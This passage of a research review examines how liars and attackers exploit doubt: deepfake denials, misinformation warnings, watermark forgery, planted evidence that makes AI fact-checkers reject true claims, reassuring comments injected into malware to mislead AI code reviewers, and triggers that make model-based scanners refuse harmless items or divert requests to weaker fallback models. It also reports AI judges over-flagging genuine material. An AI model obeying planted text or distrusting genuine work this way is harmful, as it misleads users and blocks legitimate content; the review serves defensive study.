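This contradicts the earlier results less than it seems to, because Grohmann and colleagues did not include a group that saw no reply. An apology for being drunk at work confirms the accusation, which may lower a politician's ratings. So the deepfake claim could have done better than the apology without doing better than silence, which is what Schiff and colleagues compared it with for video. Schiff's participants had also found half of the videos somewhat familiar, and people tend to believe things they have seen before. The German participants knew neither the politicians nor the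 incidents.

Belief that the video was fake accounted for only about a sixth of the difference in leadership ratings. The rest may have come from how people felt about an apology or a firm denial. As in the American experiments, the deepfake claim did not significantly change trust in the media. People who thought the video was fake tended to trust the media less, but the correlation was weak (−0.20), and their distrust may have come first.

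Many participants were suspicious of the footage even when the politician admitted it was real. After reading the apology, participants rated the two videos 4.09 and 3.32 on average, on a scale where 1 meant "not technically manipulated", 4 meant "undecided" and 7 meant "technically manipulated". Grohmann and colleagues had just explained what a deepfake is, which may have made people look for one.

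Some people reject genuine videos without encouragement from the politician. In *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media*, Barari, Lucas and Munger (2025) asked Americans to tell real videos from deepfakes. Participants often mistook a real video for a deepfake if it showed a politician from their own party in a scandal. A liar may therefore benefit most from people who already want a reason to doubt the evidence.

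### Warnings about misinformation

Warnings about false reports can also make people doubt true ones. *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News* (Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2023) cites a study by Clayton and colleagues (2020) in which a general warning about misleading information on social media lowered belief in both true and false headlines.

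Seeing a deepfake may have a similar effect. In *Deepfakes and Disinformation* (2020), Vaccari and Chadwick showed about 2,000 people in Britain a deepfake of Barack Obama, with or without the part that revealed the trick. The versions without that part left more people unsure whether Obama had said the words, but did not lead more people to believe he had. Those who were unsure also trusted news on social media less. However, the researchers could control only which version people saw, not whether they felt unsure, so distrust of the news may have come first and made people more likely to feel unsure.

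A larger experiment in late 2022 tested several kinds of warning on 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. Each participant saw two realistic Facebook posts. Depending on the group, the posts were fact-checks, tips for judging the news, or news coverage about misinformation. A comparison group saw none of these. Everyone then rated the accuracy of three true statements and two false ones on a four-point scale.

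In the United States, the two types of fact-check lowered the ratings of false statements by 0.35 and 0.37 points. The type that emphasised who had made the false claim also lowered the ratings of true statements by 0.11 points. The type that concentrated on the claim itself did not significantly affect belief in true statements in the United States, but lowered it by 0.16 points in Poland.

News coverage about misinformation had a worse trade-off. In the United States, ordinary coverage lowered people's ratings of false statements by 0.14 points, but also lowered their ratings of true statements by 0.13. If believing a false claim and doubting a true one are equally bad, these figures imply that the coverage helps only people who see false claims at least about 47% of the time. Most people see a much smaller share, so the harm from a small loss of belief in each true report can easily outweigh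 the benefit from a similar loss of belief in each false one.

Posts with tips on how to spot biased news lowered belief in true statements in both the United States and Poland. In the United States, they did not significantly lower belief in false statements. None of the posts tested significantly changed either kind of belief in Hong Kong, where the participants were younger. The posts mostly left trust in institutions unchanged, even where they made people more doubtful of true statements. Trust in the media can therefore stay the same while belief in true reports falls, which matters for the experiments on denials.

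The changes in belief had all disappeared when the researchers questioned the American participants again a week later. People who see such warnings every day might stay suspicious for longer, but this experiment did not test repeated exposure.

### Better judgment or more suspicion?

Some training programmes try to teach people how misinformation works before they see it. In *Bad News*, an online game that more than a million people have played, players gain followers by spreading misinformation and learn techniques such as impersonating people and using emotional language. Its developers compare this to a vaccine, which exposes the body to a weakened virus so that it can resist the real one.

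Early studies found that people rated fake headlines as less reliable after playing. But the players may have become either better at recognising fakes or more suspicious of everything. In some of these experiments, participants rated 18 fake headlines and only three true ones, and the researchers left the true ones out of their main analysis.

Suppose a person believes 80% of true headlines and 30% of fake ones before playing, and 70% of true headlines and 20% of fake ones afterwards. A test with only fake headlines would show an improvement, because belief in them fell by a third. But the person's ability to tell true from fake, measured in signal detection theory by d′, stays at 1.37.

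Modirrousta-Galian and Higham used a more flexible version of this method to reanalyse five studies of *Bad News* and a similar game, *Go Viral!*. They measured ability by how consistently people rated true headlines above fake ones. To measure suspicion, they used an index that Donaldson proposed in 1992,

B″ = [(1 − T)(1 − F) − TF] / [(1 − T)(1 − F) + TF]

where T is the share of true headlines that a person believes and F is the share of fake headlines. It runs from −1 for someone who believes everything to 1 for someone who believes nothing. In the example above, it rises from −0.26 to 0.26.

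The table gives the average changes in standard deviations. The comparison groups played Tetris or did nothing.

| | Ability to tell true from fake | Suspicion of all headlines |
|---|---|---|
| Played *Bad News* or *Go Viral!* | 0.17 | 0.57 |
| Comparison groups | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| Difference | 0.08 (not significant) | 0.41 |

The games therefore made people more suspicious, but there was no clear evidence that they improved judgment. In one of the studies, the extra suspicion was gone after nine weeks.

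The reanalysis also found that, in one of the original studies, *Bad News* made players more suspicious of a set of headlines in which true and fake ones were harder to tell apart, but had little effect on an easier set. If this pattern holds more generally, warnings would do most damage to true reports that resemble fakes. An attacker who plants fakes would try to create this resemblance.

Graham, Skov and colleagues found much the same in new experiments, reported in *Mixed News about the Bad News Game* (2023). Four teams of students at a Canadian university tested the game on a total of 353 people, using eight true posts and 24 false ones. Among people who played *Bad News*, belief in false posts fell by 0.58 standard deviations and belief in true posts fell by 0.51. Their ability to tell the two apart did not improve compared with that of people who played Tetris.

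An earlier study of 1,002 people in India had been an exception, finding that ability improved by 0.45 standard deviations. But everyone in that study saw the same two sets of headlines in the same order, one before the game and one after, so the second set may just have been easier. Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, in *Re-Examining the Bad News Game*, used the same headlines with 150 Indian participants and swapped the order of the sets for about half of them. They found no significant change in ability or suspicion.

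Supporters of this kind of training have replied with a much larger analysis. In *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*, Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2025) combined 33 experiments with 37,025 participants in total, including tests of both games and videos. They found that both kinds of training improved people's ability to tell reliable from unreliable news and did not make them more suspicious in general.

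The larger number of participants makes chance an unlikely explanation for the improvement, but it can't correct any flaw the experiments share. Stafford, in *Helping people spot misinformation*, points out that all the experiments came from the research group that promotes the training. If the group's fake headlines contain clearer warning signs than real misinformation does, people could learn to recognise those headlines without becoming much better at judging the news they actually see. Stafford has no evidence of such a flaw, and thinks the new analysis makes it more likely that the training works.

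Another possible answer is to add exercises that tell players whether their judgments are right, as Leder, Schellinger and colleagues did in *Feedback Exercises Boost Discernment of Misinformation for Gamified Inoculation Interventions*. Two of the game's developers were among the researchers. In one experiment, according to figures that Seabrooke and colleagues collected, suspicion rose by 0.35 standard deviations among people who only played the game and by 0.16 among those who also did the exercises. Ability to discern misinformation rose by 0.06 in the group with exercises, and the small change in the other group was not significant. In a later experiment without a comparison group, ability rose by 0.19 and suspicion fell slightly.

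The exercises probably help because they include true headlines. A player who hears only about tricks and fakes never finds out when they have wrongly rejected something genuine. Xue and colleagues helped language models in much the same way by adding harmless examples to safety training.

Researchers still disagree about how to measure success. Some subtract people's average rating of fake items from their average rating of true ones and treat the difference as a measure of how well people tell them apart. Higham warns that this difference can grow even if people haven't improved, because it also depends on how they use the rating scale. In the three-country experiment, researchers used this kind of subtraction to find that only the American fact-checks improved judgment, so Higham's criticism applies to that result. Their finding that warnings lowered belief in true statements doesn't depend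 on the subtraction.

### Fakes made to be exposed

An attacker can exploit the effects of warnings by making a fake and then exposing it. In March 2022, soon after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, ProPublica described videos that did this. Its reporters and researchers at Clemson University found more than a dozen videos that claimed to debunk Ukrainian fakes, but little or no evidence that anyone had shared the supposed fakes before the videos appeared.

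One video placed two clips of an explosion side by side. Its captions said that Ukrainian propagandists had presented the first clip as a Russian missile strike on Kharkiv, and that the second showed the footage's real source, a 2017 explosion at an arms depot. The footage was old, but the claim that Ukrainians had been passing it off as new was false.

The attacker had planted the fakes, and calling them fake was correct. Checking the footage would only have confirmed that it was from 2017. As with the fake reviews on Plansky's Amazon page, the attacker wanted people to blame the wrong party. Viewers who did had a reason to doubt other footage of Russian strikes, including genuine footage.

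A staged debunk also avoids the risk that the audience will believe the fake, as they might with an ordinary planted one. A convincing fake video of a missile strike could increase anger at Russia if nobody exposed it. In a staged debunk, the audience learns that the item is fake as soon as they see it, and the attacker decides whom to blame.

The videos had more than a million views on pro-Russian Telegram channels, but view counts don't show how many people came to doubt genuine footage. Many viewers probably distrusted Ukrainian reports already. In the closest experiments, news coverage about misinformation lowered belief in true statements slightly and for less than a week. A staged debunk could have a stronger effect because it shows people an apparent example of misinformation and names a culprit, and a campaign can keep producing new debunks. Researchers could test this by showing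 people either a staged debunk or an unrelated video, then asking them to judge whether genuine footage of the same war is real.

Attackers can also send their fakes directly to the people who check them. In 2024 the Finnish company CheckFirst described a pro-Russian campaign that it called Operation Overload. The people behind it sent false stories and doctored images to hundreds of fact-checkers and news organisations by email and on social media, often asking them to check the material.

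This resembles flooding security analysts with false alarms, although here the items really are fake. Suppose a team can check ten items a day and normally receives ten worth checking. If an attacker adds 90 more and the team can't tell which are important, it will check only about one of the original ten. The team can save time by skipping items few people have seen, but the attacker can use fake accounts to make an item look popular.

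Publishing a fact-check can also help the attacker, because it shows the fake to readers who would otherwise never have seen it and adds to the impression that fakes are everywhere. But if the team doesn't publish, people who have already seen the fake may go on believing it.

Flooding could also protect a liar. In Schiff and colleagues' experiment, a false denial stopped helping the politician when a fact-check followed it. A team busy with planted fakes may not check the denial, or may check it only after people have made up their minds.

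## AI systems as judges of what is genuine

A fact-checking team with too many items to check may hand some to an AI system. An attacker who wants people to reject a genuine item can then try to mislead the system. Experiments show that this works against a chosen photograph or claim, but there is much less evidence that planted fakes can make an AI system distrust a whole category of genuine items.

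### How a hidden watermark works

Some companies add an invisible watermark to the images their AI models produce so that a detector can recognise them later. Google calls its version SynthID. According to The Next Web's *Google’s SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake*, the mark survives screenshots and resizing, and OpenAI adopted it in May 2026.

One common type of watermark hides a message of n bits in the image. The detector reads the bits and counts how many match the company's message. If each bit of an unmarked photograph has an even chance of matching, the probability of k or more matches is

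P(k or more) = [C(n, k) + C(n, k + 1) + … + C(n, n)] / 2ⁿ

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k bits out of n. With 40 bits, about 4% of unmarked photographs match 26 or more, and fewer than one in a million match 35 or more. The company picks a threshold according to how many false positives it can accept.

Another type hides the mark in the random noise that an image model starts from. *Reject and Report* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works in Stable Diffusion 2.1, where the noise is a list of 16,384 numbers. Each number is normally equally likely to be positive or negative, but the company uses a secret key to choose a pattern of signs that looks random to anyone without the key. To check an image, the detector runs the model backwards to estimate the original noise, then uses the key to look for the pattern.

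A forger needs the key to read a watermark's pattern, but can copy the watermark without the key by running the model backwards.

### Forging a watermark onto a real photograph

A forger who wants to discredit a real photograph needs an AI-generated image with the watermark. The forger estimates the noise the model started from when it generated that image, then makes tiny changes to the photograph until running the model backwards on it gives nearly the same noise. The photograph looks the same, but the detector finds the watermark in it. Wang and colleagues warn that this could make genuine photographs appear AI-generated and so increase the liar's dividend.

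The table shows how often detectors accepted forged watermarks in three sets of experiments.

| Watermark | What the forger had | Forgeries accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Tree-Ring | One watermarked image | 95% |
| Gaussian Shading | One watermarked image | 100% |
| Four publicly available watermarks | 5,000 watermarked images | 97% on average |
| Amazon's own system | 5,000 watermarked images | 99% to 100% |
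| SemBind, designed to resist forgery | One watermarked image and the company's image model | Up to 55% |

The first two results come from *PP-Mark* (2026) and the last from Wang and colleagues. Dong, Shuai and colleagues (2025) ran the other tests in *WMCopier*, including the one on Amazon's system, which was already in commercial use. They knew nothing about how Amazon's watermark worked, but they trained an image model on watermarked pictures, and the model learned to reproduce the watermark. They then turned each target image partly into noise and had the model restore it, which added the watermark. An earlier method had succeeded against Amazon's detector only 28% to 42% of the time.

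For the four public watermarks, the researchers used a threshold that 5% of unmarked images would pass, which is too lenient for a service that checks millions of images. But the forgeries matched 95% of the watermark's bits on average, so many would probably pass a stricter test, such as one that requires 35 of 40 bits to match.

*Transferable Black-Box One-Shot Forging of Watermarks via Image Preference Models* (Souček, Rebuffi and colleagues, 2025) describes a forging attack that needs only one watermarked image, rather than thousands, and no knowledge of the watermarking method. It is less clear whether anyone can forge SynthID, Google's watermark. *Has Google’s AI watermarking system been reverse-engineered?* (Weatherbed, 2026) reports a software developer's claim to have inserted the watermark into other images, but Google denies the claim.

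Wang and colleagues propose a watermark that also records a summary of what the picture shows. If a forger copies the mark to a photograph of something else, the summary doesn't match and the detector reports a forgery. In their main test, the detector accepted none of the forgeries made by altering existing images. A forger might do better by first generating a picture of the same scene as the photograph with the image model and copying the mark from that, so that the summaries are similar.

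A forged mark misleads only people who check the doctored copy. If the photographer has published the original, anyone can check that instead, so the forger has to ensure that people see the doctored copy rather than the original.

Someone can also discredit a photograph without forging anything. Google's *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio* explains that SynthID marks files that Google's AI tools have created or edited, so a real photograph edited with them can carry a real watermark. In November 2026, Ro Khanna, a member of the US Congress, posted a picture of his father watching football. Lead Stories' *AI Watermark in Ro Khanna Football Photo Was Caused by Privacy Blurring* (2026) reports that OpenAI's checking tool found a watermark in it. Khanna explained that he had used AI to blur some family photos in the background. He then posted a version without the AI edit, and the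 tool found no watermark in it.

An attacker could get someone else's genuine photograph flagged as AI-generated by asking an AI tool that watermarks its output to make a trivial edit, then spreading the edited copy. Defences against forged watermarks would not help, because the watermark would be authentic.

### Detectors that look for traces of AI

Many AI images have no watermark, so some detectors look for other signs, such as odd textures or impossible details. *WildAIGC-Bench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 detectors and language models on 600 AI-generated or edited images that had circulated online and 638 genuine photographs of similar subjects. Individual systems wrongly flagged from 1.4% to 49.5% of the genuine photographs.

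| System | AI images caught | Genuine photographs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 46.5% | 1.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 60.0% | 1.6% |
| CO-SPY | 33.5% | 26.5% |
| FakeVLM | 66.5% | 49.5% |

FakeVLM caught slightly more AI images than Gemini, but only because it flagged more than half of all the images it was shown. On d′, a measure from signal detection theory of how well a judge tells two categories apart, Gemini scores 2.4 and FakeVLM 0.4. If 5% of the photographs a newsroom receives are fake, a photograph that Gemini flags is 67% likely to be fake. For one that FakeVLM flags, the likelihood is less than 7%, barely above the 5% for any photograph the newsroom receives.

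These are ordinary errors, since nobody had tampered with the genuine photographs. An attacker could still exploit the errors, for example by running several incriminating photographs through a popular detector and publicising the one it wrongly flags as fake.

The text around an image also affects some models' judgements. When Yu and colleagues cropped 126 AI images out of social media posts, the share that Gemini detected fell from 78% to 60%, and the share that GPT-5.6 Sol detected fell from 62% to 34%. The surrounding text had apparently helped the models recognise fakes. An attacker might therefore make a genuine photograph look fake by changing the text around it, but the researchers could not test this because they used the same files for the genuine photographs in both conditions.

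Watermark checks seem to produce fewer false positives when nobody forges the mark. In *Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection* (2026), OpenAI's tool found a watermark in 36 of 200 AI images and in none of 200 others. With only 200 images, the true error rate could be as high as about 1.5%. Text is harder to check. *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* (2026) tested a publicly available version of SynthID for text, which wrongly found a watermark in 10 of 184 paraphrased human texts, or 5.4%.

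### Planting evidence against a true claim

AI systems that check written claims usually search for evidence and then have a language model weigh it. An attacker who can publish false evidence may therefore get a true claim rejected.

*ADMIT* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 400 claims, half true and half false, about general knowledge, science, climate and health. For each claim, a program searched the web for evidence that a fact-checker would probably find. It then wrote a short passage arguing against that evidence and tried it on a fact-checking model of its own. If the verdict didn't change, it rewrote the passage, up to 50 times. Finally, it put likely search queries at the start of the passage to help the target system find it.

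The attacker planted five passages for each claim. When 11 language models read five passages in total per claim, they gave the verdict the attacker wanted 86% of the time on average. When they read ten passages, at least half of them genuine, they did so 75% of the time.

These averages combine two attacks, making true claims look false and making false claims look true. But because half the claims were true, they also set a minimum for the first. If T and F are the success rates on true and false claims, then

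(T + F)/2 = 86%

F can't exceed 100%, so T must be at least 72%. By the same reasoning, the attack succeeded on at least half of the true claims when the models read ten passages.

One natural defence, having the model judge each passage separately and then taking a vote, made the attack succeed 21 percentage points more often. The researchers suggest this is because a genuine passage often gives only part of the evidence, so the model can't reach a verdict from it alone, whereas each planted passage is written to settle the question. A fake-news classifier flagged only 53 of 2,000 planted passages.

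The attack worked best when the model had little information about a claim. In a separate test on GPT-4o, it succeeded on 52% of claims the model could judge correctly without searching, and on 98% of claims it could not settle even with a search. Breaking news may be similarly vulnerable, because few genuine reports exist yet.

The experiment was easier than a real attack in some ways. The researchers put their passages straight into the collection the system searched and gave the models no information about who had published them. The models were also much older than today's.

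Some fact-checking systems divide a claim into smaller questions and research each one. *Fact2Fiction* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack on two such systems and lists discrediting true claims among an attacker's possible aims. The attacker first has the system check the claim, reads its explanation, and then plants evidence against the reasons it gave. Using the explanations raised the success rate by up to 12.4%. The explanations that help honest users judge a verdict also let an attacker see which evidence to contradict.

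Planted text can also discredit genuine documents as a group. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes a planted passage that calls the correct answer outdated, warns that many documents give it, and supplies a false replacement. GPT-4o-mini repeated the false answer in the published examples. When Wu and colleagues tried this method with one planted passage per claim, GPT-4o gave the verdict the attacker wanted on 16% to 50% of claims, depending on the subject.

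Like blocker documents, each of these passages targets one question. In one test, Wu and colleagues put the passages for 100 claims into the same collection, and a passage written for one claim rarely turned up in a search about another. Most of the claims were unrelated, though, so the test gives little evidence about whether fakes about one town would affect genuine reports from it.

### Mistakes that need no attacker

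Chatbots sometimes label genuine images as fake because of a software fault. Schenk (2026), in *Google Gemini SynthID AI Watermark Detector Appears To Mix Up Results*, found that Google's Gemini chatbot gave every file in a conversation the same watermark result as the first. It reported a watermark in a real photograph checked after an AI image, and missed the watermark in an AI image checked after a real photograph. Google told Schenk in July 2026 that it had fixed the problem. Before then, an attacker could have discredited a genuine photograph by getting a journalist to check an AI image first in the same conversation.

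Berg (2026), a photographer, reported to Google in *Systemic False Positive in SynthID Attribution for Professional Photography Workflows* that Gemini had labelled one of Berg's own pictures as mostly or entirely made by Google's AI. Berg had edited the picture with ordinary software and suspected that sharpening selected areas had caused the detector's error. That explanation came partly from Gemini, and one picture isn't enough to confirm it, so the cause is unknown.

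Models can also reject genuine material because it is unfamiliar, as Kim and colleagues found with scientific papers published after the models' training. The same could happen with photographs of recent events. Yu and colleagues report that Kimi K3 correctly rejected a picture of the Hollywood sign on fire, partly on the grounds that the sign had survived. If the sign burned down next year, a model relying on that outdated information might reject real photographs of the fire.

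Some models already mistake one category of genuine news for fake more often than another. Lai (2026), in *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?*, gave four models real articles from the same collection and asked whether each was fake. DeepSeek-V3.2 wrongly labeled entertainment news as fake 10.1 percentage points more often than hard news, such as politics and crime. The gap was 8.8 points for GPT-5.2, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash showed no comparable difference. Rewriting the entertainment articles in the style of hard news had little effect, so the models were probably not reacting to style alone.

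Some of this suspicion could be reasonable, since the models saw only the text and a claim about a celebrity's private life is often harder to verify than one about an election. But when Lai told DeepSeek-V3.2 to act as a fact-checker of entertainment news, its false positives fell by about half and it caught roughly as many fakes as before, so much of its distrust had not helped it catch them.

Fact-checking archives may encourage a similar bias. According to figures in *Fact-check?* (2026), only 11% of PolitiFact's articles and 29% of Snopes' conclude that a claim is true or mostly true. Fact-checkers choose claims that look doubtful, so a model that treated their archives as a fair sample would overestimate how many claims are false. An attacker could skew the archives further by sending fact-checkers fakes, as the people behind Operation Overload did.

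Chatbots would make fewer errors of some kinds if they were more suspicious, because they also treat fakes as genuine. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) found that several chatbots gave misinformation when asked about fake content, even after it had published articles exposing the fakes.

### What the Cloudflare study shows about code scanners

Cloudflare (2026), which runs small programs called Workers for its customers, found one padded with thousands of lines telling AI reviewers that the code was harmless. To test whether such text works, its researchers inserted similar comments into 100 malicious scripts and had seven language models judge them over 18,400 calls.

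Without the comments, the models detected 67% of the malicious scripts on average. Detection fell to 53% when comments made up less than 1% of a file, and rose to 98% when they made up between a quarter and a half. Cloudflare concludes that a few reassuring comments can mislead a model, while a large number reveal the attack.

File size probably explains much of this pattern. The same number of comments makes up a smaller share of a larger file, so the scripts with under 1% comments tended to be larger, and the models missed most of the largest scripts anyway.

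| Size of script | Number of scripts | Detected without comments | Detected with 20 comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 100 KB | 36 | 94.1% | 99.0% |
| 100 to 500 KB | 18 | 100% | 100% |
| 500 KB to 1 MB | 3 | 70.8% | 63.6% |
| 1 to 3 MB | 10 | 70.0% | 72.5% |
| Over 3 MB | 33 | 17.6% | 12.3% |

Among scripts of similar size, 20 comments never changed the average detection rate by more than about 7 percentage points, but the effects on some individual models were larger. One model's detection rate fell from 90% to 67% with 20 comments, while another's rose from 65% to 91% with 1,000.

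The language of the comments also affected detection rates. With 1,000 comments per script, one model detected 68% of the scripts when the comments were in English and 82% when they were in Russian, but another model detected 91% with English comments and 86% with Russian ones.

Every script in the study was malicious, so the results don't show whether the first model would also block harmless scripts by Russian-speaking programmers. As with the early tests of *Bad News* that counted only fake headlines, the extra 14 points could reflect better judgment or just more suspicion. To find out, researchers would have to add the same comments to harmless scripts. They would also have to test ordinary Russian comments, since all the comments in this study insisted that the code was safe.

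If the model became more suspicious of all code, an attacker could get a rival's harmless program blocked by adding many reassuring comments to it.

### Twenty fakes from one town

Suppose a newsroom uses an AI assistant to check videos from the public. In one week the newsroom receives twenty videos of a flood in a small town, and its staff find that all of them are fake. A resident then sends a genuine video of a flood there, and the assistant rejects it. The rejection could be category-level distrust, but it could also be an ordinary error or a sensible response to the fakes.

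The assistant should become somewhat more suspicious if more fakes are likely. Suppose it had seen 95 genuine videos and 5 fakes from the town. Twenty more fakes would make 25 of the 120 videos fake, or 21%. If passing a fake is four times as bad as rejecting a genuine video, the assistant should reject a video when the chance that it is fake is above 20%, as in the earlier example. It would therefore be right to reject the new video if nothing set it apart from the fakes.

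An attacker would find it easier to discredit a town the assistant knows less about. If the assistant's earlier experience were equivalent to only ten videos, with the same 5% share of fakes, the twenty new fakes would raise its estimate of the probability that a video is fake to 68%.

Suppose the resident's video comes with a second recording of the same flood from another angle, and that genuine videos are ten times as likely as fakes to have such support. The probability that the video is fake falls to about 3% if the assistant knows the town well, and to 18% if it doesn't. Both are below the threshold, so the assistant should accept the video. An assistant that still rejects it because of where it comes from is showing category-level distrust.

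One rejection would not prove this, because the assistant might have rejected the video anyway. A proper test would give fresh copies of the assistant different histories, then show them all the same well-supported genuine videos.

| What the assistant sees first | What the comparison measures |
|---|---|
| Nothing | How often it rejects these videos anyway |
| Twenty genuine videos from the town | Whether simply seeing many videos from the town affects it |
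| Twenty exposed fakes from another town | Whether fakes make it more suspicious of everything |
| Twenty exposed fakes from the same town | Whether fakes make it more suspicious of that town in particular |

A higher rejection rate in the last group than in any other would be clear evidence that the assistant distrusts the whole category. If it rejected 5% of genuine videos in one group and 15% in another, researchers would need about 140 videos in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They should also include new fakes, to see whether the assistant had become better at recognising fakes or only more suspicious. They should repeat the test with the twenty fakes placed in turn in the assistant's conversation, in an archive it searches and in its training data, because the effect may depend on where they appear.

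No published experiment appears to have tested an AI system in this way. Schenk found a fault in Gemini that looks similar, in which a real photograph failed after an AI image, but the chatbot was repeating an old result and would have done so wherever the photograph came from. Huang and colleagues came closer by training a guardrail on mostly genuine jailbreaks that named ChatGPT, but much of the added suspicion also applied to rival chatbots.

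Laubrock found that most models overreact when told how common AI-written texts are, which suggests that a newsroom assistant might overreact too. However, Laubrock gave the models a percentage, whereas the assistant would have to estimate how common fakes are from twenty examples.

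## Defences, and whether the attacks justify weaker refusals

The newsroom's assistant at least gave a verdict on the resident's video. When a model refuses to give one, the operator needs a rule for handling the item, and an attacker can exploit any rule the operator might choose.

### When a check gives no verdict

If a system passes items that the model refused to check, an attacker can get malware through by causing a refusal. If it blocks them, an attacker can get a rival's file blocked by planting text in it that causes a refusal. If it sends them to human reviewers, an attacker can make the model refuse thousands of harmless items so that the reviewers fall behind. ESET warns that attackers could steer AI agents towards actions that require human review, then exploit the delay.

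Some operators may not know what their system does when the model gives no answer. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, when a misuse filter flagged a request that a program had sent to Claude Fable 5, the program got a refusal and no answer, unless the customer had arranged for a second model to take over. The result then depends on how the customer's code handles a missing answer. Cloudflare saw a similar failure in some flagship models, which returned garbled text or refusals when scripts contained 1,000 or more planted comments. Its detection rates exclude malformed answers, so the 98% it reports for heavily padded files covers only files that got a usable verdict.

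Suppose a public software library's scanner refuses 100 uploads on an ordinary day, and its reviewers can clear 200 a day. An attacker then uploads 2,000 harmless packages at once, each with text that makes the scanner refuse it. Reviewing these alone would take ten days, but ordinary refusals keep arriving, so the backlog shrinks by only 100 a day and takes 20 days to clear. If the reviewers take uploads in order, an ordinary upload refused just after the attack waits ten days. The 2,000 ordinary uploads refused over the 20 days wait five days on average.

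The library also has to decide whether to publish an upload while it waits.

| What the library does with refused uploads | A malicious package at the end of the flood | Ordinary uploads |
|---|---|---|
| Publishes them | Available until another check catches it | No delay |
| Rejects them | Never available | The library rejects 100 a day, with or without the flood |
| Publishes them, then reviews them | Available for ten days | No delay |
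| Holds them until someone reviews them | Never available, if the reviewer recognises it | Wait up to ten days |

Reviewers can reduce the harm by first taking uploads from authors with a good record. Suppose these make up 90 of the 100 ordinary uploads each day. Only newcomers' uploads, about 200 over the 20 days, then queue behind the flood, and they wait nine days on average. The total wait for ordinary uploads falls from 10,000 days to about 1,800, but newcomers bear all of it. Attackers also gain a reason to steal an established author's account, which the Hades malware already tried to do.

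Software can also remove the planted text and scan each package again. If this produces a verdict on 95% of the 2,000 packages, the reviewers can clear the remaining 100 the same day.

Zscaler recommends a cooldown period, during which nobody can install a newly released package. With a seven-day cooldown, the flood would delay only about 600 ordinary uploads beyond the normal wait, by three days at most. But urgent security fixes would also arrive a week late unless the library made exceptions for them.

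Passing refused items is the least bad rule when another check examines them independently, or when wrongly passing one does little harm and is easy to reverse. Blocking is better when wrongly passing an item could do severe harm and only the owner can write in it. For example, a legitimate package's author can delete an odd comment and upload the package again within minutes. Blocking works badly for web pages with reader comments or complaints with attachments, because a stranger can add the trigger. Human review works best when refusals are rare enough for people to keep up and a short delay does little harm.

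An operator who decides whether to pass or block refused items by the share that are harmful is open to another attack. Using the figures from the earlier example, blocking is better if more than 20% of refused items are harmful. Suppose 40 of the library's 100 ordinary refusals are malicious. After the flood, the share is 40 out of 2,100, or 1.9%, and passing everything looks better. This is the reverse of the attack with planted fakes, because the attacker adds harmless items to make the judge less cautious. The library can avoid the mistake by calculating the share separately for uploads outside the flood, if it can tell them apart.

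Anthropic's own products use a different rule. When a filter flags a request to Fable, a less capable Claude model answers it, so the user still gets help. But this means an attacker can direct an attack to the weaker model by setting off the filter. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, the blogger paddo (2026) quotes Anthropic's tests of how well Fable 5.1 resists prompt injection. In one test, the system sent 64% of requests to the weaker model, and every successful attack came from that model's responses, with none from the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself.

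The two groups of requests aren't directly comparable, because the filters pick out those that look most dangerous. Fable 5.1 is also not immune, since 8 of the 29 successful attacks in a test of agents that operate a computer didn't involve a weaker model. But the results suggest that operators who rely on a fallback should test it against attacks as carefully as the main model.

### Keeping planted text away from the model

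A scanner can delete a program's comments before the model reads the file. Cloudflare calls this "trivial but highly effective", though it did not test the method. An attacker could then move the text into variable names, which Cloudflare suggests replacing with neutral ones. Messages that the program can display are harder to remove because some, such as a ransom note, may be evidence of the program's purpose.

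Deleting comments also destroys evidence, because text meant to influence a model can reveal an attack. A scanner could have a conventional program search for such text and record it before the comments are deleted.

When the item is a document or a web page, the model has to read its text, so the system must mark that text as material to examine, not a request to follow. Models sometimes treat marked text as a request anyway, but training methods such as SecAlign can make this less likely. Xiao's agents also did better when told to check warnings against official records. However, a model that applies this check too strictly could ignore a genuine warning that appears only in the document.

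Marking the text doesn't help if a guardrail searches the whole input for forbidden subjects. The operator would have to tell the guardrail that a file sent for malware analysis may contain dangerous text that the user isn't asking about. But people could then disguise requests for weapons advice as files to analyse. One way to limit this is to let the model return only a verdict and a list of suspicious lines, so that a disguised request gets no useful answer.

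### Using several different checkers

Suppose three checkers each catch 90% of harmful items, wrongly flag 1% of harmless ones, and make their mistakes independently of one another. The table shows what happens if an attacker finds a trigger that makes one checker flag or refuse everything containing it.

| Rule | Harmful items caught | Harmless items blocked | Harmless items blocked with the trigger |
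|---|---|---|---|
| Use one checker | 90% | 1% | 100% |
| Block if any of three objects | 99.9% | 3% | 100% |
| Block if at least two of three object | 97.2% | 0.03% | 2% |

Adding more models to check content protects against overblocking attacks only if blocking an item requires flags from more than one of them. If an operator adds a second and third model and blocks whatever any of them flags, the attacker has three models to try instead of one.

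The figures depend on the checkers being independent. Triggers made for Llama Guard 3 often worked on Llama Guard 2, but hardly ever on GPT-4o. Models from different developers should therefore give better protection than versions of the same model, although their developers may train them to refuse many of the same subjects. A conventional scanner is probably the most independent choice, since weapons text doesn't make it refuse. Antivirus companies lost much of the protection that independence gives when they copied one another's verdicts.

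Running three checkers on every item costs more and takes longer. An operator can save money by running the second and third only when the first flags an item or refuses, but then any item the first wrongly clears gets no further check.

### Limiting what planted fakes can do

A judge that learns how common fakes are can limit how many examples it counts from each source. In the first worked example, an attacker needed 188 planted fakes to get the whole category blocked. If the judge counts at most five items per account, the attacker needs 38 accounts, so the limit helps only if accounts are hard to get.

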